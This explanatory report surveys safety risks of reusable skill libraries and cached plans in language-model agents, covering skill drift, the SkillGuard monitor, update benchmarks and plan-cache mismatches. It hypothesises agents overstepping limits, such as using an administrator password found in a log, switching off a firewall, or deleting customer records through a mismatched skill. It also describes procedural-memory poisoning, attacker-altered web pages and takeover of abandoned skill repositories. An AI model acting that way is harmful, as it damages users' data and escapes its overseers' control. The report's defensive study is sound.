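# Safety risks of reusable skill libraries and cached procedures in language model agents

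## What agents store and how they reuse it

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, over several steps to complete a task. By default, it keeps nothing it learned from earlier tasks. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

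After a task goes well, many agents now save the method, or a person writes it down for them, and the agent follows it the next time a similar task comes up. This saves effort and often improves results. But the agent also reuses decisions made for the earlier task, even though the server may have moved, a different person may be asking, and nobody may reread the method before the agent acts on it.

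The raw material is the trajectory, the record of one task: what the agent saw and what it did, in order. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write each step as a pair p = (o, a), an observation and the action that followed it. Short-term memory holds the current trajectory and disappears with the session. Long-term memory survives the session, and Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish three types. Take an agent that puts web services into production:

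- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment (the production cluster is in Frankfurt).
- Experience memory records past actions and how they turned out (Tuesday's deployment failed because the database was not ready).
- Procedural memory holds reusable instructions for doing something (update the database first, then restart the service).

Dash and colleagues argue that an attacker gains most by altering procedural memory, because it governs execution directly. A false step in a procedure is already an instruction, whereas a false fact has to pass through the agent's reasoning before it does harm.

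### Skills, tools and facts

A cached procedure is any saved way of doing a task. The main forms are skills, workflows and plan templates. A skill is a saved package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. An agent's skill library is the set of skills it can use across sessions. A workflow describes a goal and the steps that reach it, extracted from one or more trajectories. A plan template is a past plan with its specific details removed, which the agent fills in for a similar request.

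Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counted at least six structurally different things that papers call "skills", including program code, written lessons and small sets of extra model weights. The difference matters for safety because a reviewer can read code and text but not weights.

A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a file write. It does not specify when the agent should use it or what to do next. A skill combines such operations into a sequence, with some description of when the sequence applies and when it is finished. Jiang and colleagues compare a tool to a system call in ordinary software and a skill to a library routine. A stored fact is neither a tool nor a skill because it only describes how things are. A plan that the agent makes for one task and then discards is not a skill either.

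Their formal definition makes a skill a tuple of four parts, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C : O × G → {0, 1} is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent observes (O) and its goal (G) and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation.
- π : O × H → A ∪ Σ is the policy. It takes the observations and the history so far (H) and returns either an action from the set A or another skill from the library Σ, so skills can call skills.
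- T : O × H × G → {0, 1} is the termination condition, which returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether it succeeded or not.
- R = (name, params, returns) is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill.

In practice, C is often a score between 0 and 1 with a cut-off, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The definition doesn't require C to depend on who is asking or on whether the cluster has changed since the skill was written. These factors affect C only if they appear in the agent's observations. The tuple also omits the skill's side effects. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes effects in its own six-part definition, but only those the skill's author intended.

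### From a Minecraft library to a file format

Reusable skill libraries took their present form in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023), which had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing small programs. When a program failed, the system returned the error messages to GPT-4 so it could try again. When another GPT-4 instance, acting as critic, judged that the program had done its task, the system added the program to a library so that later programs could call it.

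The library helped unevenly. With it, the agent needed an average of 21 rounds of prompting to reach iron tools, compared with 29 without it, but 11 rounds to reach stone tools, compared with 9. The gain was clearer when the researchers moved the agent to a fresh world with an empty inventory and tasks it had not seen. It made a golden sword there in 18 rounds, while the version without a library took 30. When the researchers gave the library to AutoGPT, another agent, which had solved none of the four new tasks on its own, it solved three of them at least once in three attempts. A procedure can therefore help an agent that took no part in the run that produced it, and a mistake in the procedure can spread to other agents in the same way.

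In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) stored text instead of code. Their agent practised on training tasks, retried after failures and kept all the trajectories. It then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns shared by successes on different tasks, and wrote down lessons from both. Each lesson starts with a count of two. The model raises the count when it endorses or improves the lesson, lowers it when it disagrees, and drops the lesson at zero. Zhao and colleagues chose this scheme because even a successful trajectory can be poor and teach the wrong lesson.

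Agent Workflow Memory (Wang et al., 2024) describes an agent that learned routines, or workflows, for using websites. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five sites, the agent reached a success rate of 35.5% with GPT-4. The best earlier agent without human-written workflows had reached 23.5%, and a system with 14 workflows from human experts had reached 33.0%. A language model, not a person, judged whether each run had succeeded, and only the runs it passed became workflows. The agent also built new workflows from old ones. After learning to find a place by name on a map site, it used that routine as the start of a longer one for looking up the place's zip code, so an error in the first routine would have carried over into the second.

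Anthropic then turned skills into a file format. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the package, which is built around a file named SKILL.md. The company published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and Cursor and GitHub were among the adopters. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified". Research grew with the format, and of the 124 papers that Li surveyed up to the end of May 2026, 103 date from 2026.

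Some agents now write skills in this format themselves. Hermes, which Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* presents as self-improving, creates skills from its own experience and revises them as it uses them. OpenClaw, a personal agent, has a similar feature called Skill Workshop. Both can also install skills that strangers published in public marketplaces.

### What a SKILL.md package contains

A skill in this format is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in it, SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The header must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

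The agent does not read all this at once. A model can attend to a limited amount of text at a time, and text costs money by the token (a word or piece of a word), so agents load a skill in stages. For a deployment skill the stages would look like this:

| Part | In the deployment skill | When the agent loads it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "deploy-web-service", with a sentence on when to use it | At startup, for every installed skill | About 100 tokens |
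| Body of SKILL.md | The steps, the known pitfalls, how to confirm success | When the agent judges the skill relevant | Under 5,000 tokens recommended |
| Other files | A guide to undoing a bad release; a script that restarts the service | When a step calls for them | No set limit |

Loading in stages affects oversight because the agent chooses a skill after seeing only its name and description. The applicability condition C of the formal definition therefore consists of a sentence or two of prose and the model's reading of it. The model can also run code it has not read. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents includes a script that extracts the fields of a form, and the model can run the script without loading its code. This saves tokens and gives the same result every time.

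The header contains little information about where a skill came from or when it last worked. An optional "compatibility" field can list what the skill needs from its environment, but according to Agent Skills guidance, most skills do not need this field. An optional, free-form "metadata" field can hold the author and version number. The format has no standard field for the date of the last successful run, evidence that the skill is sound, or the changes it makes to the systems it touches. Individual products can add some of this information. The Hermes template, for instance, has a version number and sections for pitfalls and verification.

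### One skill through five steps

Reuse has five steps: write, store, retrieve, execute and revise. Suppose a developer asks an agent to deploy a new version of a booking service to production. The agent packages the code, sends it to the cluster and gets an error, because the new code uses a database column that does not exist. It runs the script that adds the column and restarts the service. The service responds normally and the developer is satisfied.

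In Hermes, this deployment of the booking service would give the agent reason to save the procedure. According to *Skills 系统*, the Chinese edition of Nous Research's manual page on skills, the agent creates a skill after completing a complex task with five or more tool calls, finding a way past an error, being corrected by the user, or discovering a non-trivial workflow. The agent must then generalise the procedure. Agent Workflow Memory does this by prompting a model to replace specific details with placeholders, so that "booking service" would become "{service-name}". The model decides which details to replace. If it overlooks the address of the booking database, later deployments of different services may alter that database.

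Hermes saves the skill as a folder on the user's machine. Its manual shows an agent-made skill for this same job, "deploy-k8s" (Kubernetes, or k8s, is software that runs services on a cluster). Voyager stored each program in a database, indexed by an embedding of its description, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. In both systems, the entry remains available after the conversation that explains it has ended. The next agent to open the skill will find the instruction to run the database script, but may find no explanation of why the first agent needed it.

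Three weeks later, another developer asks for a release of the payments service. Retrieval selects which stored items enter the agent's context for this task. An agent that uses SKILL.md packages already has their descriptions in context and opens the package that seems to match. Voyager retrieved the five programs whose descriptions were most similar to its current plan and the feedback from the game. ExpeL retrieved the successful trajectories whose tasks were most similar to the new one. All three methods select by similarity, and the payments service resembles the booking service in most ways that a description would mention.

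When an agent executes a skill, it follows the instructions, runs any scripts and adapts where the text leaves room. How much it adapts depends on the form of the skill. An agent given the written instruction "add the missing column" can detect that no column is missing, while a script that adds the column will try to add it anyway.

*Revise.* The payments service starts slowly, so the agent lengthens the waiting time in the skill. Hermes lets the agent replace a stretch of text, rewrite the whole skill or delete it, and Nous Research recommends the first because it uses the fewest tokens. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, every change in its Skill Workshop takes effect immediately and is announced, and the previous version is saved so that the change can be undone. Agent Workflow Memory's basic loop has no revision step and only adds new workflows to the existing memory after each task.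 In systems that do revise skills, the agent retrieves the edited version for the next task.

### What reuse gains

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current measurement of how much skills help agents. It tested 87 tasks in eight domains, each with and without a set of skills prepared by human contributors, on 18 combinations of a model and the software around it, and used automatic tests to decide whether each run passed. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models already know more of the procedures from training.

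SkillsBench supplied relevant skills with each task, but a deployed agent has to find the right skill among many others. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested the effect of this difference on 84 of the benchmark's tasks. In the easiest condition, the agent was told to load the prepared skills. In the next, it could choose whether to load them, and in a harder one, they were mixed with irrelevant skills. Performance dropped substantially from each of these conditions to the next, although the right skills were always available. Li and colleagues report that finding the right skill is usually not the bottleneck. The two results are compatible if the difficulty of finding a skill depends on how many others the agent has to search through.

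The benefit also depends on who writes the skill. When agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task, they did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points on the three combinations that Li and colleagues tried. Some of the skills went unused, writing them took effort away from the task, and some were wrong but confidently worded. The booking service differs somewhat because its deployment skill records a run that worked, whereas those agents wrote skills before they had solved anything. Agent Workflow Memory, which also learned from completed runs, did show gains. Together, these results suggest that skills work better when they come from a successful run or a competent human author than when a model guesses at a procedure unaided.

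None of these figures measures safety. A benchmark run passes if the final result satisfies the test, so an agent could pass even if it switched off the firewall to deploy the service.

### The argument from past success

Reusing a procedure without examining it afresh rests on a piece of reasoning that designers rarely need to write down: it worked before, so it is safe to use now. Jiang and colleagues come close to it when they argue that a skill people have verified in several contexts is more reliable than a plan the agent improvises, for the same reason that a tested library function is more reliable than code written on the spot. As a claim about reliability this is sensible, and the SkillsBench results support it. To get from "reliable" to "safe", and from "verified in several contexts" to "worked once", takes further assumptions. Reconstructed in full, the argument needs at least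 seven premises:

1. The world is unchanged. The cluster, the database and the deployment commands still behave as they did on the day of the first run.
2. The new task fits. The payments service is like the booking service in every respect on which the procedure depends.
3. The request is as legitimate as the earlier ones. Whoever asks for a release today has as good a right to it, and as good a purpose, as the first developer had.
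4. All effects were seen. The first run changed nothing beyond what the agent and the developer noticed, such as leaving a copy of the customer data in a temporary folder.
5. Success meant acceptable conduct. The agent got the service running without, say, using an administrator's password that it came across in a log.
6. The source was honest. Nobody planted a step in a web page, an error message or a downloaded skill that the agent drew on.
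7. What runs is what was checked. The instructions and scripts are the same ones that passed review, with no later edit by the agent or by an outside publisher.

An agent that improvises has to check the current state of its environment because it has nothing else to go on, but a working procedure removes much of the reason to check. Without a stored skill, an agent can also misjudge a task, obey a planted instruction or take a forbidden shortcut, and it has no tested sequence to keep it on course. Improvising is therefore probably no safer than reusing a careful human-written skill in a stable setting.

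Taking more care when a skill is saved would help with only some of the assumptions behind it. A reviewer who reads the trajectory of the first deployment can look for hidden effects, forbidden shortcuts and suspicious sources, but can't know the state of the cluster three weeks later, which service someone will want to release then, or who will be asking. Those conditions have to be checked when the agent retrieves and runs the skill, although reuse is supposed to save the work of checking at that point.

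## Skills that go out of date

Trusting a skill because it worked before means assuming that the systems it acts on haven't changed. But other people often control the cluster, the database and the deployment commands, and they can change them without knowing that the skill exists.

Skill drift occurs when a skill becomes wrong because the outside world changed and its text did not. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies one common cause, a new release of the software that a skill describes. The paper calls the result silent staleness, meaning that the agent can still find and load the skill, but nothing marks the guidance as obsolete. An agent that follows it may get an error message or a plausible but wrong result.

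A skill that fails may have gone out of date, or it may have been wrong from the start, like those that agents in SkillsBench wrote before they had solved anything. One can tell which by running the skill in the setting it was written for, where an outdated skill will still work. The distinction determines which safeguards can help, since a review when a skill is saved can catch an original error but not later drift.

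Nobody has a good estimate of how common drift is, and *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills from GitHub, lists this as an open question. The way skills spread probably makes drift worse. In that dataset, 50.5% of the skill files are exact copies of another file. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traces about 2.2 million cases of a GitHub project adopting a skill and describes a supply chain with no registry, versions or provenance. An author who corrects an outdated skill therefore has no standard way to reach the people who copied it.

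Agents also have a reason not to check whether a skill is out of date. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one task for each of ten software projects. It averaged 8.68 out of 10 with only a skill describing the project and 8.64 with only the source code. Each run used about 52,000 tokens with the skill and about 273,000 with the source code. An agent that relies on the skill therefore uses about four-fifths fewer tokens, but it doesn't read the code that would show what has changed since the skill was written.

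### Which changes matter

If a monitor raised an alarm whenever anything mentioned in a skill changed, most of the alarms would be useless. Suppose the deployment skill contains the version number 2.4 twice. A comment at the top records that the author tested the skill with version 2.4 of the cluster's client program, and a later instruction installs exactly that version (a pinned dependency). The cluster's operators then stop accepting clients older than 3.0. The comment is still true, but the install line now breaks the deployment. A monitor that searches for "2.4" treats both lines alike.

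Even the install line is at risk from only some new releases. If version 2.5 appears while 2.4 is still available and the cluster accepts 2.4, the skill works as before.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, build their method on this difference. They define an environment contract as a testable assumption about the outside world that must stay true for the skill to work. It may concern a service, a package, a configuration setting, a data format or a way of logging in. On their definition a skill drifts when such a contract fails, so a changed value that the skill does not depend on is not drift at all. Each contract is a record with four parts, c = (t, r, v, e):

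| Part | The install line | The comment |
|---|---|---|
| Type (t) | Package version | Package version |
| Role (r) | Operational | Incidental |
| Value (v) | Client 2.4 | Client 2.4 |
| Evidence (e) | The line that installs the client | The comment at the top of the file |

### How SkillGuard checks a skill

SkillGuard, the program that Fan and colleagues built, works through a skill in four steps.

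1. It extracts every mention of the environment. Fixed text patterns in 15 families pick out web addresses, version numbers, environment variables, cloud regions and the like. A language model then looks for assumptions that have no fixed form, such as the expected layout of a server's reply.
2. The model labels each mention. It is operational if the skill relies on the value to run or to give a correct result, and incidental if the value could change without affecting what the skill does. A typical skill yields 15 to 40 records.
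3. SkillGuard checks the operational records and ignores the rest. It compares them with a list of known changes or, where it has no list, with live sources such as package registries and the responses of web addresses.
4. Where a check fails, a language model repairs the skill. It receives the skill, the failed record, the passage concerned, instructions for that kind of change, and the old and new values if SkillGuard knows them. It writes two candidate repairs, and SkillGuard accepts the first that passes an automatic test.

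The third step decides whether a known change affects a contract. Each change has a type, an old value, a new value and a source. SkillGuard reports a violation only if the contract is operational, the two types are compatible, and the contract's value agrees with the old value of the change. The values agree if they are the same or one contains the other, ignoring differences of spelling and punctuation. They also agree if they share two meaningful words or parts of words, and for some types one shared part is enough. A change from "client 2.4" to "client 3.0" would match the install line in the table. It would also match the text of the comment, but SkillGuard would not report a violation there because the comment is not operational.

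So the method depends heavily on the labels. Fan and colleagues had two people label 200 mentions by hand and compared their labels with SkillGuard's. Of the mentions that SkillGuard labeled operational, 89.5% were actually operational. It found 83.4% of the operational mentions, and nobody would be monitoring the assumptions it missed.

### How well it detects drift

To test the program, Fan and colleagues assembled DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs that each combine a skill with a change or with no relevant change. They started from 49 software-engineering skills that Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had collected for *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a benchmark of whether skills help programmers' agents. The set has three parts:

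- 174 controlled drifts. One language model proposed them, another judged them, and the researchers settled the disputes.
- 107 real drifts, taken from package registries and published lists of changes.
- 599 negative controls, on which a good monitor stays quiet. In 49 nothing changed, in 300 only the formatting changed, and in 250 a value changed that the skill did not depend on.

The comparison included simpler monitors and a simulated trial run of each skill. The trial run served as an upper limit because it assumes a complete working environment.

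| Method | Drifts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of every value, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Scanner for outdated packages | 11% | 10% |
| Text comparison | 30% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% |
| Simulated trial run | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no alarm on any of the 599 negative controls, which puts its true false-alarm rate on such cases below about 0.6%. Every alarm it raised on known drifts was correct, a precision of 100%. The contrast with the 40% is less certain, because Fan and colleagues do not state how many cases that figure is based on. The share of drifts SkillGuard found ranged from 24% to 76% depending on which of five language models it used, while precision stayed at 100% with all five.

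In these tests, the researchers gave SkillGuard the list of changes. A deployed monitor usually does not have such a list, so they also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills against live sources, having fixed the correct answers in advance. Of these skills, 22 contained at least one confirmed drift. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86% precision), and missed the other ten that had drifted.

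An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a skill is current, since 10 of the 35 skills it passed had drifted. The finding that 22 of the 49 skills had drifted also does not mean that nearly half were broken. The researchers later reclassified the two apparent false alarms as real drift, and one of them was a documentation page that had moved and left a redirect, which the same paper elsewhere gives as an example of a change that may be harmless.

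### Repair, and what the repair test misses

The repairing model succeeded in 2 of 20 cases (10%) when it was told only that a skill was stale. It succeeded in 25 of 32 cases (78%) in a single round when it was given the failed contract. Much of this gain seems to come from knowing what changed. With a plain description of the change and no contract record, the model succeeded in 12 of 20 cases (60%), and the difference between 60% and 78% is not statistically significant. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, SkillGuard had to find the drift before repairing it. It found 8 of 11 drifted skills and repaired 3.

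A repaired skill counts as a success if its text contains the new value and no longer contains the old one. The test does not run the skill. Suppose the cluster's deployment service moves to a new address, and the new service deploys to all regions unless the request names one. With the address replaced, the skill would pass the test, but it would now release the payments service in every region. The test also does not check that the new value is in the right place or that the surrounding steps still make sense.

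The literal test also errs in the other direction, rejecting some valid repairs that express the new requirement in other words. This matters less, because a more flexible version of the test accepted only three more of the 174 cases (168 versus 165).

Changes to authentication, the way a program proves who it is, were the hardest to repair. SkillGuard detected two of the three such changes and repaired none. When a service moves from a stored password to short-lived access tokens, the skill needs a new sequence of steps, which swapping one value for another cannot produce. The sample is tiny, but a mistake in this kind of repair could expose a credential.

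### Updating a skill after a release

SkillGuard has to discover that something changed, whereas Repo2Skill-Evo, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, gives an agent the complete list of code changes in a new release and tests whether it can update a set of skills. The benchmark covers 105 releases of 57 software projects. For each release, two language models drafted skills for the old version, and an expert chose the better set, corrected it and checked it against the old code. The researchers then identified by hand every line in the skills that the release had made obsolete. The median release made 92 lines obsolete, with a range of 5 to 375.

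An agent should change all the stale lines and leave the others alone. Let G be the set of stale lines and R the set of old lines that the agent deleted or rewrote. The benchmark then computes:

- recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|, the share of stale lines that the agent changed;
- precision = |G ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the agent's changes that fell on stale lines;
- F1 = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|), which is high only when both of the others are.

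If a release makes 92 lines of a skill set stale and an agent changes 80 lines, including 55 of the stale ones, its recall is 55/92 (60%) and its precision is 55/80 (69%). Its F1 is 110/172 (64%). The agent leaves 37 stale lines for the next agent to follow and rewords 25 lines that the release did not affect. An agent that rewrote all 1,000 lines of the skill set would reach 100% recall, but its precision would be only 9% and its F1 only 17%.

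Six agents made three attempts at each release. Their average F1 scores ran from 29.9% to 69.7%:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Affected files reached | Lines changed per stale line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% | 1.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% | 2.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% | 0.42 |
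| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% | 0.30 |

MiniMax-M2.5 edited too little, reaching about half of the affected files and changing only 22.6% of the stale lines. In a fifth of its runs, it changed nothing. This was partly because it used up its allowance of 50 turns in more than two-thirds of its runs. GPT-5.4 caught 74.6% of the stale lines, more than any other model, but it did so by editing too much, changing nearly three times as many lines as were stale.

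Telling an agent to be more thorough would make it miss fewer necessary updates but make more unnecessary edits. A missed update leaves a known hazard in place, while an unnecessary edit replaces text that an expert had checked with text that nobody has, and may remove a warning or limit that was still valid. The score also penalises harmless rewording, which may account for many of the extra edits.

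Duan and colleagues also tested whether the agents were struggling to find the right files. On 20 of the hardest releases, they told each agent which files contained stale lines. Average F1 rose from 32.8% to 45.0%, so most of the difficulty remained. The agents still had to work out which statements in a file depended on the changed code.

These scores describe models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The benchmark includes only releases that made some skill content obsolete, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. It also counts a stale line as dealt with once the original wording is gone, whatever the agent wrote in its place. Two language models judged the replacements separately and gave the best agent 1.38 out of 2 for describing the new interfaces correctly, but nobody ran the updated skills on real tasks.

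### When an outdated step does harm

Most of this evidence concerns reliability, and an unreliable skill is often just a nuisance. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that 21,800 skills listed on public marketplaces were no longer at the address given. A user who tries to install one gets nothing. If a skill uses a deployment command that no longer exists, the agent gets an error and can stop, ask or look up the new command.

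An outdated step is dangerous when it still runs. Version 2.3.0 of the web framework Flask, one of the Repo2Skill-Evo releases, shows how a single skill can contain both a step that fails visibly and one that fails silently. Earlier versions let a program choose a mode, such as development or production, through an environment variable and read the mode back from a property of the application. The new release removed both. A script line that reads the property now fails with an error, but a line that sets the variable still runs and has no effect on Flask, so the agent can continue as if it had chosen a mode.

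In Flask the consequences are probably small. They would be larger if the deployment skill emptied a test database before each release and an administrator had since moved live customer data to that database's address. The skill would then delete the customer data without any command failing. The user gets an error message only if the change happens to break a command, and whether a command breaks is unrelated to how much harm it can cause.

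The agent may keep using the outdated value despite the mismatch. Han and colleagues found a similar failure with a skill that was not out of date. They told an agent to put four files in a particular folder. Without a skill, the agent did so and passed all 16 checks. With a skill whose template named a different folder, it followed the template and failed 14 of them. They tested only one agent, running a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), and 92 of the benchmark's 98 skills had no significant effect on results. Still, if a concrete value in a skill can override an explicit instruction in the task, it can presumably override a hint that the server has moved.

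An incident at Amazon resembles a failure caused by an outdated skill. In March 2026, Amazon staff reviewed several recent outages of its shopping site. Amazon says that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wider role of AI in the outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the review meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that its own systems let a user's error spread too far. A wiki page is not a skill, and in this case a person chose to act on the advice. An agent with permission to deploy can act on an outdated skill without any person involved.

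### When an outsider controls what changed

The changes described so far were accidental. Jiang and colleagues describe a deliberate version, which they call skill drift exploitation. An attacker who controls part of the environment, such as a web page that a skill visits, alters that part to change what the agent does. The skill itself stays the same, so a reviewer who compares it with the approved copy would find no difference.

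Holzbauer and colleagues found that two of the three marketplaces they examined, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, do not store all the skills they list. Their installation tools fetch each skill from its author's GitHub account when a user installs it. When an author renames or abandons an account, the old name can become available, and whoever registers it can publish something else at the address the marketplace still lists. GitHub blocks the reuse of only some popular names.

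The researchers found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories vulnerable to such a takeover. Half of these skills had 25 downloads or fewer, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers registered the account names themselves so that no one else could, and told the marketplaces. They report no attack that used this route. The third marketplace, ClawHub, distributes its own copies of skills and so largely avoids the problem.

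In this case the marketplace's listing is out of date, and the victim is someone installing the skill. An installed skill can have the same weakness if it downloads a script from an address its owner has since given up. (A publisher can also keep the address and deliberately change the page after a review, which is a matter for version control.) Checks for drift do little against a takeover. SkillGuard could report a dead address, but once an outsider registers it, the address responds again, and a monitor that tests only for a response would pass the skill.

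### What a live check leaves out

The most direct way to find out whether a procedure still works is to try it. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a commercial system from the first author's company that does this. Unbrowse records how a website's own pages exchange data with its servers and saves these routes as skills, so that an agent can call the servers without opening a browser. Every six hours, it repeats a stored request and compares the structure of the reply with the structure on file. If a field has disappeared or changed type, Unbrowse marks the route for another check. It did not yet automatically withdraw routes that kept failing. Deciding when to retire a skill is partly a matter of deciding who has the authority to retire it.

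The schedule covers only requests that fetch information, which Tham and colleagues consider safe. Unbrowse can't routinely test a request that places an order or deletes a record, because the test would carry out the action. The schedule therefore skips the steps that could do the most damage when they go out of date. A structural check can also pass a reply that has all the right fields but comes from the wrong database.

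An agent could avoid some of this by running the whole deployment skill, including the script that alters the database, on a separate test cluster before using it in production. That would reveal a removed option or a changed default, provided that someone had updated the test cluster along with the production one.

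## Procedures reused for tasks they do not fit

A skill can be up to date and still be wrong for the task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the test records created before June from the booking database. The agent selects the matching rows, deletes them, confirms that none remain, and saves these steps as a skill. A week later, someone asks it to delete the customer records created before June. The database and its commands haven't changed, so the saved steps would run without an error. But the company must keep some customer records for its tax returns, and nobody can recreate the rest. The saved steps don't include a backup or a request for approval, because the test records didn't need them.

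A skill's applicability conditions should prevent it from being matched to a task it does not fit. For a skill that deletes test records, one condition is that the records are disposable. Repeating the original task shows whether the skill is stale or was poorly matched. If it still deletes test records correctly, the skill is current and the match was wrong, so a drift monitor such as SkillGuard would not flag the problem.

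Few systems store a skill's applicability conditions in a form that a program can reliably test. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) reports that systems express these conditions as metadata, natural-language descriptions or embeddings. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends that skill writers also list the cases in which a skill does not apply. This is hard for an agent that writes a skill from one successful run. For example, if the agent deleted only test records in that run, nothing in the run showed that the skill should be limited to test records.

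### How Agentic Plan Caching works

*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reuses plans to save money. An expensive model plans a task once, and a cheap model adapts the plan to later requests.

1. **Extract a keyword.** A small model (GPT-4o-mini) reduces the request to a word or phrase for its general goal. Its prompt tells it to leave out details of the particular problem.
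2. **Look it up.** The system searches its cache for exactly the same keyword.
3. **On a hit, adapt the template.** A small model (Llama-3.1-8B) fills in the stored plan for the new request. Another model, which has access to the documents, carries out each step and reports back.
4. **On a miss, plan afresh.** A large model (GPT-4o) writes the plan. After a successful run, the system strips the log of lengthy reasoning, names and numbers, and stores what remains under the keyword.

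In one example, the system answers a question about Costco's 2019 working capital ratio and stores a template for finding current assets and current liabilities and dividing the first by the second. When a question about Best Buy in 2021 yields the same keyword, the small model reuses the template and correctly gets 1.19.

| Workload | Cost without cache | Cost with cache | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
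|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company reports) | $4.03 | $1.86 | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | $3.35 | $2.03 | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| QASPER (research papers) | $2.14 | $0.78 | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | $1.14 | $0.85 | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | $1.34 | $0.81 | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| GAIA (research with tools) | $69.02 | $16.27 | 37.6% | 37.0% |

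On average, the cache cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy. It also cut running time by 27.28% on 100 FinanceBench questions.

Much of the lost accuracy came from weak adaptation of the templates rather than wrong matches. When Zhang and colleagues used a different small model (Qwen-2.5-7B) to adapt them, accuracy on FinanceBench was 90.0%. With exact keyword matching, 46% of questions hit the cache and accuracy was 85.5%. When the researchers also accepted keywords that were more than 60% similar, hits rose to 64% and accuracy fell further, to 77.0%. If the other answers stayed the same, nearly half of the extra hits turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

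Exact matching can still produce a wrong hit, because the system discards details before comparing. Both deletion requests could become "record deletion". The system also removes details from plans, so the stored template would no longer refer to test data. The small model sees the new request, but it is prompted to keep the structure of the old plan. After a hit, the published algorithm never checks whether the template fits and never goes back to the large model. In these experiments a bad match produced only a wrong answer, but an agent with write access to the booking database would delete the customer records.

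### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Many caches compare embeddings of whole requests instead of keywords. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. "Check email" and "send email" have a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, although they need different tools. "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" mean the same thing and score about 0.65. Any threshold low enough to match the two stock-price requests also matches the two email requests.

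Basu also tested a method that replaces names with placeholders and looks up the resulting pattern. It found a match for 69.3% of requests, but only 48.1% of the matches were correct. Basu's own method looks up the action and its target together, so it separates checking email from sending it. It treats people, dates and amounts as parameters to fill in later. It might not separate the two deletion requests, because both delete records from the same database and "test" and "customer" look like parameters.

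Ignoring parameters is often the right choice. Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, point out that booking a ticket from Hefei to Beijing takes the same steps as booking one from Changsha to Shanghai. Their system, AgentReuse, removes the places and dates, then reuses a plan if the rest of the request has the same type of intent as an earlier request and a similarity to it of at least 0.75. It correctly judged whether requests were similar enough in 94.6% of cases. That figure weights missed and false matches equally, although a missed match delays the user by about 25 seconds and a false match produces a wrong response. An agent can safely swap one city for another but not "test" for "customer", and the form of the sentence does not show which swaps are safe.

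A larger skill library contains more procedures that nearly fit a given task. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents between 5 and 100 skills to choose from, including the one intended for the task. As the number of skills grew, the precision of the agents' choices, measured against the intended skill, fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success stayed stable, partly because related skills also helped. An agent can therefore follow a procedure meant for something else without a drop in its success rate.

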